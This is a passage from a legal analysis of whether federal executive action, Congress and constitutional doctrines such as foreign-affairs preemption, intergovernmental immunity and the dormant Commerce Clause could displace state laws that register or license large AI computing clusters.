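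The FCC would have trouble showing that it has the authority to bar state AI laws. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because Congress had not given it the power to impose one. The commission's powers mostly concern communications by wire and radio, which have little to do with how a developer divides its chips between research and serving customers.

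The Commerce Department's list was due in March 2026. The department still had not published it in April, when the federal government joined its first suit against a state AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay held up the FCC, whose deadline runs from the list's publication.

### Conditions on federal money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme pays states to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. Under the order, a state with a listed AI law cannot receive the programme's "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies must consider whether to reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce one during the grant.

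The Supreme Court set out the main limits on conditions attached to federal funding in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld the condition because Congress had stated it clearly and it was related to safe travel, a main purpose of highway spending. Congress also may not use funding conditions to coerce states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money, which made up over 10 per cent of a typical state's budget.

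A state that lost broadband money over a chip register would have good arguments on clarity and relatedness. Congress created the programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, so states had no warning of the condition when they joined. The state could add that the Commerce Department may not impose a condition that Congress did not write. To address the relatedness objection, the order directs the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. That would be hard to show for a register, because listing a state's large computing clusters does not make it harder to lay broadband cable in rural areas.

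Even a valid condition would leave the register in force. The state could refuse the money and keep its law.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

The federal government is known to have opposed a state AI law in court in two cases, each time by supporting a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed.

The first case concerned Colorado's SB 24-205, which required developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. On 24 April the federal government filed its own complaint in the case. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had directly joined a suit against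 a state AI law.

The Justice Department alleged that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July. There is no known ruling on the government's claim.

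The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the federal government filed a statement of interest in August 2026. Such a filing gives the government's views without making it a party to the case. On 20 August a federal judge was still considering whether to block the ban, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

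xAI has also sued California over an AI transparency law. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge* (2026) lists that law as "upheld", though this may mean only that a judge declined to block it at an early stage.

None of these laws regulates hardware, and the government's claim against Colorado would not apply to a register that treats every cluster owner alike. Against a hardware law, the task force would more likely argue that it interferes with interstate commerce and that existing federal rules preempt it, two other grounds named in the order. The order gave states a well-funded opponent without strengthening either argument.

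### Earlier attempts in Congress

In 2025 Congress considered a much broader ban as part of a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban was first proposed for ten years, and a compromise would have shortened it to five years. A Senate version made the ban a condition of broadband funding, much as the executive order later did. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December, days before Trump signed his order.

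### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would impose new federal duties on AI developers and bar some state laws for three years.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would require a developer with revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and hire a federally licensed auditor. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules. The draft would not license training runs, register clusters, or cap research computing.

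Under the draft, states could not establish, keep in effect or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as the acts a developer performs or directs "with respect to an artificial intelligence model prior to its deployment". These include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States would keep their generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on what happens once a model is in use.

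The sponsors and their critics disagree about how much state law the draft would displace. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would turn three state laws on frontier developers, including California's SB 53, into national standards. It would also displace a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock thinks courts would read the draft to displace much more. He writes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but that courts have interpreted similar phrases by looking at what a state law does in practice.

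His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If California's argument had succeeded, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by wording it as a ban on sales.

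If courts took the same approach to the June draft, its effects would probably be as follows.

| State law | What it regulates | Probable result under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| In-state register | Who owns large clusters, where they are and how powerful they are | Survives |
| In-state licence | Training | Void |
| Out-of-state rule | Training, through a condition on sales | Void |
| Foreign-customer ban | Sales of computing power, whatever the customer does with it | Survives this clause |
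| California's SB 27 | Mostly research and training | Mostly void |
| New York's data centre moratorium | Permits for large data centres of every kind | Survives |

The register would survive because owning a cluster is not an act "with respect to" any model. That could change if the state also asked what each cluster was training. An identity check like the one in California's SB 1047 would be harder to decide, because that check covered sellers of computing power, but only when a customer used enough to train a very large model.

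A state might defend the in-state licence by arguing that it binds the cluster's operator, who may not be the developer. This argument would probably fail, because refusing the operator a licence stops the developer's training run. The out-of-state rule closely resembles California's meat law. The rule applies when a developer sells a model, but the developer can comply only by getting permission for the training.

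SB 27's cap on research computing would directly restrict training and experiments. Its waiting period is harder to classify because it would limit how a developer uses a model that may already be on sale. California could argue that the waiting period regulates use after deployment, but the restricted use is developing other models, so a court that looked at the practical effect would probably strike it down. The state would have a better chance of keeping a required minimum of computing power for risk mitigation, to the extent that it covered monitoring models already in use.

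If the draft became law in early 2027, the bar would last until early 2030. *Analyzing SB 27* predicts that AI will overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that is right, the bar would cover the whole period in which SB 27's supporters think a cap matters most.

The sponsors never introduced the full draft. In July they instead introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and no later action is known. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

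### What Congress may not do

Congress has the power to displace a state training licence, but it must do so by regulating private companies, not by giving orders to state legislatures. The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting but a 1992 federal law barred most states from authorising it. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law because it restricted what state legislatures could enact. The Court saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one.

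Every preemption clause restricts states in some sense, so the Court had to explain why most are valid. Under its test, the federal law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private parties. The Airline Deregulation Act meets this test, even though it provides that no state may "enact or enforce" certain laws on airline prices and routes. In substance, it gives airlines a right to set prices and choose routes free of those state laws.

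The June draft would probably pass for the same reason, since it would give developers a right to build models, subject to federal rules and the state laws the draft preserves. A moratorium with no federal safety rules behind it would be somewhat more open to challenge, because a state could argue that it merely commands state legislatures. Congress could reply that the moratorium gives developers a right to be free from state regulation, much like the right it gave airlines.

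Congress can avoid most of the problem by drafting carefully. It could displace SB 27's cap with a statute that let developers divide their computing power as they chose, but a statute ordering California to repeal SB 27 would be void. Congress also could not order California's Office of Emergency Services to run a federal register of clusters. The draft avoids this by letting state attorneys general choose whether to receive companies' reports.

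### One national rule or state rules for now

The sponsors of the June draft argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warned that fifty different laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Having several state registers could cause this problem on a smaller scale. If one state counted 16-bit operations and another counted 8-bit operations, identical clusters might have to register in one state but not the other.

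Bullock also doubts that any state could run a complex technical programme for out-of-state companies as well as the Commerce Department could. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, but the auditors work for the companies they audit, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. His doubt is a serious objection to a state training licence, which requires officials to judge whether an unfinished model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to a register, because recording addresses and chip counts takes little expertise.

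The lack of a federal statute also has drawbacks. On 12 June 2026 the federal government used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime, set up abruptly and without due process for the company. A federal licensing law could give developers known standards and a right to appeal.

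The main argument for state action is that states have passed several laws on frontier AI while Congress has passed no comparable one. The June draft copies some of SB 53 almost word for word. Bullock opposes the draft as written, mainly because it would block state laws that legislators might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become clearer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects to separating development from deployment, because the core safety work on a model happens during development.

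Bullock would accept preemption if Congress displaced only the kinds of state law it replaced. Federal audits would then displace state audits, but a state could keep its register or training licence until Congress created a federal one. The June draft does not always follow this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to keep ownership information on file with state agencies, and that the draft has no equivalent. Those filings cover companies rather than hardware, but they are the closest any state has come to enacting a frontier AI register.

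Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

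## Foreign customers and the federal government's own computers

States have the least freedom when their laws single out foreign countries or interfere with the federal government's work. In both areas, courts have struck down state laws that no federal statute expressly barred. The foreign-customer ban would probably fail for this reason, and a state could not make a federal laboratory apply for the in-state licence.

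### The Supreme Court's foreign-affairs cases

The broadest limit on states comes from an inheritance dispute. An Oregon resident died in 1962, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans matching inheritance rights, let Americans receive money from estates there, and would not confiscate what the heirs received from Oregon. State judges therefore had to assess foreign governments, and some denounced communist ones in the process.

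The Supreme Court ruled against an Oregon inheritance law in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), although states have always regulated inheritance and federal lawyers did not claim that the law unduly interfered with diplomacy. The Court found it sufficient that the law affected foreign relations "in a persistent and subtle way", and did not rely on a conflicting treaty or statute.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) has a firmer legal basis because Congress had acted. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, which was under military rule. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions and authorised the President to ban new American investment, or to lift the sanctions if national security required it. The Court unanimously ruled against Massachusetts, even though both governments wanted to put pressure on Burma.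 The President could not offer Burma's rulers full relief from sanctions while a state kept its own in place, and the state was penalising business that Congress had left lawful.

The California law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) required disclosure, as a register does. Insurers had to reveal every policy that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and heirs could find unpaid claims. An insurer that refused could lose its state licence. President Clinton meanwhile negotiated agreements that favoured voluntary settlements. By five votes to four, the Court held that California's law interfered with the President's policy, even though none of the agreements expressly barred state disclosure laws.

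*Zschernig* is the hardest of these cases to rely on. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in her *Garamendi* dissent that the Court had not relied on it since 1968. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Case Law Index Corporate Farming and Land Ownership Laws* also lists a challenge to a Nebraska law that limited land inheritance by foreigners living abroad. A federal court found that the law did not improperly interfere with foreign affairs, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1972. A challenger is therefore safer if it can name a federal policy that the state is disrupting.

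The Commerce Clause is also stricter for foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which Japan already taxed at full value. The Court struck down the tax and added two tests to those it uses for trade between states. A state tax may not create a substantial risk that several nations will tax the same thing and, more important for computing rules, it may not stop the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade.

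The Court later relaxed that test for laws that treat domestic and foreign companies alike. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld a California method of taxing multinational companies despite protests from foreign governments, partly because Congress had known about the method for years and had not stopped it. But a law that openly favours domestic business is still likely to be struck down. In 1992 the Court invalidated an Iowa tax that applied to dividends from foreign subsidiaries but not to those from domestic ones.

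### Arkansas's ban on foreign-controlled mines

Litigation over cryptocurrency mines in Arkansas is the closest real test of the foreign-customer ban, although it concerns limits on who may own a computing facility rather than who may buy from one.

Arkansas's Act 636 of 2023 bars people and companies linked to certain countries from holding farmland, and bars businesses they control from acquiring any land in the state. Act 174 of 2024 forbids the same people and companies to own any share of a "digital asset mining business". The attorney general can order them to sell within 365 days and go to court if they do not.

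Both acts take their list of countries from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control arms exports. The sponsor of Act 636 told senators that the list had 24 countries, including China, Russia and Haiti, and mentioned the Chinese balloon that had recently crossed the United States. A sponsor of related mining legislation said of foreign-owned mines, "we're going to ask them to leave our state".

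Jones Eagle runs a data centre on about two acres of leased land in Arkansas County. It supplies space, power, cooling and internet service for its customer's mining computers, much as some AI data centres do for their tenants. Jones Eagle's manager, Jimmy Chen, was born in China, moved to the United States as a child in 2003 and is an American citizen. His company holds a controlling interest in Jones Eagle.

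| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The governor's administration publicly refers the company to the attorney general over possible "significant ties to China" |
| September 2024 | The attorney general demands company documents, and the demand arrives one day before the deadline |
| 13 November 2024 | Jones Eagle sues |
| 25 November 2024 | A federal judge temporarily blocks enforcement against Jones Eagle and Chen |
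| 9 December 2024 | The judge issues a preliminary injunction, which protects Jones Eagle while the case continues |
| 29 April 2025 | In a related case, the same judge blocks all of Act 174, for everyone |
| 14 January 2026 | Lawyers argue the state's appeal in the Jones Eagle case |

Jones Eagle's *Complaint* (2024) asks the court to declare both acts unconstitutional. The company argues that federal law preempts them and that they violate the guarantees of equal protection and due process, the Commerce Clause, and the ban on taking property without compensation. The judge ruled only on preemption, because courts try not to decide constitutional questions early. She added that the company had the stronger argument on the other claims.

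#### Why the judge blocked the laws

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Redacted Preliminary Injunction Order* (2024) compares Arkansas's acts with the federal system for reviewing foreign investment. CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies, examines certain deals one at a time for national security risks, and the President can block a deal. Arkansas instead banned whole categories of owner, so Act 174 would forbid a Chinese company from buying a mine beside a military base even if the President allowed the purchase.

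Arkansas and the federal government also define foreigners differently. By the judge's reading, an American citizen who lives in Hong Kong is a "prohibited foreign party" in Arkansas, although federal investment law does not treat that person as foreign. The federal government wrote the ITAR list to control arms and has no general policy of banning citizens of the listed countries from owning businesses. Arkansas's two acts could also come to cover different countries, because Act 636 follows the current federal list and Act 174 uses the list as it stood on 1 January 2024.

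The judge treated *Zschernig* as controlling. The Oregon law in that case had only led judges to assess foreign governments, and Arkansas went further by naming countries and restricting their citizens' business. She therefore found that Jones Eagle would probably win on both conflict and field preemption.

In the second case, a trade group, the Arkansas Cryptomining Association, challenged all of Act 174. The act also contains a permit system for mines, which the state's Oil and Gas Commission runs. The *Notice of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas blocks the permits along with the ownership ban, because the judge declined to separate them from the rest of the act. A state that put the in-state register and the foreign-customer ban in one statute could lose both in the same way. It should pass them separately, or at least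 provide that each part remains in force if a court blocks the other.

#### The appeal

KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership* (2026) reports that Arkansas defended its acts as ordinary regulation of land, health and safety, and argued that federal review of foreign investment is narrow and does not authorise any deal. Jones Eagle replied that states that target particular countries could create conflicting national policies. The judges asked whether the case had come too early, since the dispute over the state's demand for documents was still unresolved. They could therefore decide the appeal without settling the preemption question.

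Pittman's *Foreign Ownership of Ag Land* lists no decision as of July 2026, and no later ruling is known. Both injunctions are preliminary, so no court has issued a final judgment on either act.

Arkansas has a reasonable chance on appeal. The judge wrote that federal law deliberately leaves deals like Jones Eagle's outside CFIUS review. But the Supreme Court held in the Puerto Rico oil case that a gap in federal law does not usually prevent a state from acting. The judge also relied on an early order in a challenge to Florida's limits on land ownership by people who live in China. In 2025 the appeals court in that case ruled 2–1 for Florida. It held that most of the challengers had no right to sue, and it thought their preemption claims were unlikely to succeed. A federal judge in Texas also rejected an argument that CFIUS review preempts a state law, according to the National Agricultural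 Law Center.

### The foreign-customer ban

Federal rules generally leave American data centres free to rent computing power to Chinese companies. A state could therefore defend the foreign-customer ban by saying that it was filling a gap, much as Virginia did when it banned uranium mining.

The ban would still be harder to defend than Arkansas's land law. States have restricted foreigners' ownership of land for more than a century, and the Supreme Court upheld several such laws in 1923, but states have no comparable history of choosing which countries' companies may buy a service. The state would also have difficulty describing the ban's purpose as local, because a model that a Chinese company trains in Nevada is no more dangerous to people in Nevada than one it trains in Texas. A court would therefore probably conclude that the state was concerned with national security.

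The ban would also be cruder than the federal rule for data centres abroad, which allows case-by-case licences and exempts small amounts of computing power and recommender systems. A state ban with no exceptions would stop a Chinese retailer from renting ten chips in Nevada to recommend products to its customers. Federal officials might prefer to keep such work in the United States.

A state's definition of a foreign customer could conflict directly with a federal decision. In 2025 President Trump approved the restructuring that left ByteDance with a 19.9 per cent stake in TikTok's American business. If a state copied Arkansas's rule that any foreign share makes a customer foreign, TikTok's American business could not rent any chips there. A threshold of 50 per cent would avoid that conflict but would leave the list of countries in place.

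A challenger could add a claim under the Commerce Clause, because the ban openly treats foreign buyers worse than American ones and lets one state set terms for trade with particular countries. Limiting the ban to computing power that the state owns or pays for might not prevent preemption, since Massachusetts lost in *Crosby* even though it restricted only its own purchases.

The ban would therefore probably fail, though a win for Arkansas on appeal would improve its chances. Congress could also permit the ban. In 2007, a federal judge blocked an Illinois law against investment in Sudan. Congress then passed a statute that let states sell their holdings in companies that did certain kinds of business there.

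### Identity checks

A customer identity check is less intrusive than a ban because the sale can go ahead. But *Garamendi* shows that a disclosure rule can still intrude on foreign policy, and the risk would depend on the details of the check.

Suppose a state required data centres to record the name, owners and payment details of foreign customers only. A Japanese company would have to identify its owners to rent 50 chips, but an Ohio company could rent 50,000 without doing so. The state would struggle to justify this as a safety measure, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. The rule would also overlap with the identity checks on foreign cloud customers that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. That proposal is not in force, so it does not preempt state law today. If it became final, a challenger could make an argument like the one that defeated Pennsylvania's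 register of foreign citizens in *Hines*.

A requirement to ask every large customer the same questions, like the one in California's SB 1047, would be much safer. The state could even have every customer name its parent company and the country where that parent is based. Some answers would reveal Chinese ownership, but the same requirement would apply whatever the answer.

How officials used the answers would matter too. If they investigated only customers with Chinese parent companies, or published a list of them, a court might conclude that the state was pursuing a foreign policy despite using a neutral form. If a state noticed a possible export violation, it could pass the record to BIS and leave the decision to federal officials.

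The same reasoning protects the in-state register, but the out-of-state rule is more open to legal challenge. If California adopted that rule, a French developer that trained a model in France would need the state's permission for that training before it could sell the model in California. The rule does not single out France, but it would let a state official judge work that another country had already regulated. If the French government objected, the developer could argue that California was interfering with the federal government's ability to speak for the United States on trade.

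### Immunity for federal operations

A separate doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, protects the federal government's activities from state control. It goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank. Today a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or treat the government or its contractors worse than others. Congress can waive this protection, but only in clear terms.

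Courts read waivers of federal immunity strictly, including waivers that involve permits. Congress had told federal facilities to meet state air pollution standards, so Kentucky required Army bases and other federal sites to obtain state permits. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the duty to meet the standards did not include a duty to obtain permits. Congress changed the law the next year, and federal sites must now obtain state air permits. A federal data centre may therefore need a state permit for its backup generators, but no known statute requires it to get a state's permission to train a model.

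#### A state licence for a federal contractor

Contractors have less protection than the government itself, but a state cannot use a licence to override the government's choice of contractor. In 1954 the Air Force hired a company called Leslie Miller to build facilities at a base in Arkansas. The state convicted and fined the company for bidding and starting work without a state contractor's licence.

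The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956). Federal law required the Air Force to choose a responsible bidder, which meant checking its experience, ability and finances. Arkansas's licensing board considered much the same things, so requiring a licence would have let the state review a decision federal officials had already made.

New York's A3356 would create the same problem, because its fitness test also covers a company's experience and character. If the Defense Department hired a developer to build a high-risk system in New York, the state could not reject the company on those grounds. The in-state licence is somewhat different because the state would assess the safety of a training run, not the competence of the company, but it would still let the state stop work that a federal agency had ordered. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in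 2022 when it ruled against California's attempt to stop private companies from running immigration detention centres for the federal government.

#### Laws that single out federal work

*United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned Hanford, a federal site in Washington state that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. A 2018 state law made it easier for federal contractors' workers there to get compensation by presuming that their jobs had caused certain diseases. The law did not cover state employees or other private workers, so the extra costs fell on the federal government and its contractors.

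Congress had allowed states to apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land. The Court unanimously held that this permission did not clearly extend to laws that discriminate, and it struck down the 2018 law. A state worried about military AI therefore could not require a licence only for clusters used for Defense Department work.

Exemptions can cause the same problem. New York's order on data centres excludes the state-backed Empire AI. If a licensing law exempted Empire AI but covered a similar machine that a company ran for a federal agency, the company could argue that New York was favouring its own contractors over federal ones.

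### Laboratories, federal land and shared clusters

A court would probably refuse to apply the four test laws to the government's own machines and leave them in force for everyone else.

| Cluster | In-state register | In-state licence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal laboratory's own machine | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Private cluster on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction | Does not apply unless Congress agrees | Does not apply unless Congress agrees |
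| Private cluster on other federal land | Probably applies | Probably applies to commercial training |
| Commercial cluster that does some federal work | Applies, except to classified facts | Applies to commercial training, but probably not to a run that a federal agency ordered |

**National laboratories.** Private companies or universities run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under contract, but the government owns the sites. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that a federal facility doing federal work is protected from direct state regulation even when a contractor runs it. Illinois therefore could not require a licence for a government-owned machine at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

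Ownership may be less clear for newer machines. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a 100,000-chip Blackwell system for Argonne, as a partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle. Each chip is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second, so the whole system would exceed twice the threshold in the test laws. If a private partner owned such a machine and used part of it for its own customers, the state would have a fair claim to regulate that part.

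The Energy Department has chosen sites on federal land in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee where private companies could build AI data centres. Moving onto federal land does not by itself free a company from state law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest.

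When a state gives the federal government exclusive jurisdiction over land, as with some military bases, state laws passed afterwards generally do not apply there unless Congress consents or the state reserved the power to pass them. An AI licensing law enacted in 2027 would therefore generally not apply to existing sites of this kind. Two data centres on federal land in the same state could face different rules, depending on decades-old transfer documents.

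A company that rents a third of its cluster to the Defense Department would still have to register the cluster. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed North Dakota to demand monthly reports from companies that shipped alcohol to military bases. Reporting made the sales more expensive but did not stop the government from buying.

The licence would apply to the company's commercial training runs but probably not to a run that the Defense Department had ordered. Many cases would fall between these. If a developer trained a general model for all its customers and the department later bought access, the training would still be commercial work. If the department paid for half of the training in advance and set some of the requirements, the developer would have a better claim to immunity. A state could reduce such disputes by exempting only runs that a federal agency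 had ordered in a written contract before they began.

Under California's proposed cap on research computing, developers could usually still do federal work. Suppose a developer uses 40 units of computing to serve customers and 60 for research, including 20 for the Defense Department. If customer use stayed the same, a 50 per cent cap would allow 40 units of research, so the developer could finish the government's work by cutting its own research. If all 60 research units were for the department, the developer would have to cut federal work or find customers for another 20 units. It could then argue that California was limiting what the federal government may buy.

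## The Commerce Clause and computing across state lines

Courts can strike down a state law because of its effect on other states, even if it doesn't conflict with any federal statute. A developer may employ researchers in California, train its models on chips in Texas and sell to customers in all 50 states, so one state's rule about training will affect business in others. The dormant Commerce Clause limits such effects. The in-state register would easily satisfy it, and the in-state licence probably would too. The out-of-state rule and California's proposed cap on research computing are more doubtful, because both would govern work done in other states.

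### Discrimination, burden and control

Courts are strictest with state laws that discriminate, meaning that their wording, purpose or practical effect favours local businesses over competitors from other states. To save such a law, the state must show that the law serves a legitimate local purpose that no neutral rule could serve as well. Maine did this in 1986, when it defended a ban on live baitfish from other states. The fish could carry parasites, and nobody had a reliable way to inspect them. A state could not defend a law that let its residents buy only models trained on in-state clusters if the law's purpose was to attract data centres.

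Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face an easier test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Such a law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Courts also consider whether a less burdensome rule would have worked as well. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although it already had a packing plant in California. Complying would have meant building a second plant for $200,000, and the Supreme Court struck down the order.

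In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer companies to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states. A company that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts had to consider Connecticut law first. The Court criticised laws whose "practical effect" is to control commerce wholly outside the state. If courts applied those words broadly, the out-of-state rule would fail, because its practical effect is to control training elsewhere.

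### The pork case

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that broad reading. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs that lack room to turn around, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would initially bear most of the cost. Producers estimated that compliance would raise farmers' costs by 9.2 per cent. They conceded that California treated its own farmers the same way, so they could not claim discrimination.

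All nine justices refused to adopt an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that *Healy* and two earlier cases concerned states that tied local prices to prices elsewhere to protect local businesses. He pointed out that many ordinary laws change behaviour outside a state. For example, high income taxes lead people to move away, and environmental rules influence where companies build factories.

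The justices divided over the producers' other claim, that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court weigh the producers' costs against the law's moral and health benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

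In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), pork producers lost their challenge to a California law even though a majority of justices agreed with them on each of two questions. Six justices thought courts could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the producers had adequately alleged a substantial burden. The producers needed a majority to agree with them on both questions, and only four justices did.

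*Ross* is a less secure precedent for upholding AI laws than for upholding pork laws. Justice Amy Coney Barrett voted for California because she thought judges could not weigh a moral objection to cruelty against economic costs. She wrote that she would have let the claim proceed if they could. A state would defend a training licence by pointing to the lives and property it might save, which are easier to compare with a company's costs. Five of the justices who decided *Ross* might therefore have been willing to hear a *Pike* claim against an AI law with equally widespread costs. The state could still win, since courts traditionally give weight to safety rules, but it would need evidence that the licence makes people safer.

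*Ross* also left in place some limits on a state's control of conduct outside its borders. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that let a state official scrutinise company takeovers nationwide. Four justices had objected that Illinois directly regulated deals between people with no connection to the state, whereas California regulated only pork that companies chose to sell there. Gorsuch added that other parts of the Constitution help courts decide the limits of each state's authority.

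### When a state may require registration or a licence

An older group of cases concerns the certificates that states require outside companies to get before doing business there. In *Eli Lilly v. Sav-On-Drugs* (1961), an Indiana drug company sued a New Jersey shop to stop it from selling Lilly's products below a fixed price. New Jersey's courts refused to hear the suit because Lilly had no certificate, which required little more than a copy of its charter and a few facts about its capital, business and address. The Supreme Court sided with New Jersey. It accepted that a state could not demand a certificate from a company that only shipped goods to local wholesalers. But Lilly also had a Newark office and 18 employees who promoted its drugs to doctors, hospitals and shops around the state, which the Court considered local business.

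*Allenberg Cotton Co., Inc. v. Pittman* (1974) reached the opposite result. A Memphis merchant agreed to buy a Mississippi farmer's crop through a local broker, and sued when the farmer refused to deliver. Mississippi's highest court dismissed the suit because the merchant had no certificate. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 8 to 1. The merchant had no office or warehouse in Mississippi, and the cotton was on its way to mills in other states. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a short filing and a fee of $20 to $500 were a small burden, and that the filing gave residents useful information about companies they might deal with.

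The owner of a large cluster has a building, a power connection and tens of thousands of chips in the state, a much firmer presence than Lilly had in New Jersey. The in-state register and licence therefore have the local connection these cases require. A Texas developer that sells to New Yorkers over the internet, with no office or staff in New York, looks more like the cotton merchant. It could argue that New York may not require it to get permission before entering the market.

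That argument is weaker than it would have been in 1974. Justice John Marshall Harlan had noted in *Eli Lilly* that a purely interstate business might have less protection from a regulatory licence than from a tax. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court let states require online sellers to collect sales tax even without a physical presence in the state. A court would probably treat the out-of-state rule as a condition on a product and apply *Ross*.

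#### Conditions attached to registration

A state takes a greater risk if it uses registration to gain power over a company's business elsewhere. When an out-of-state company registers in Pennsylvania, the state treats it as having agreed to be sued there over anything it does anywhere. Robert Mallory, a Virginia resident, used this rule to sue Norfolk Southern, a railroad then based in Virginia. He alleged that his work in Ohio and Virginia had exposed him to carcinogens.

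In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Pennsylvania's rule did not violate the railroad's right to due process. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but saw "a good prospect" that the rule violated the Commerce Clause. He could identify no legitimate local interest in a dispute between out-of-state parties over events outside Pennsylvania.

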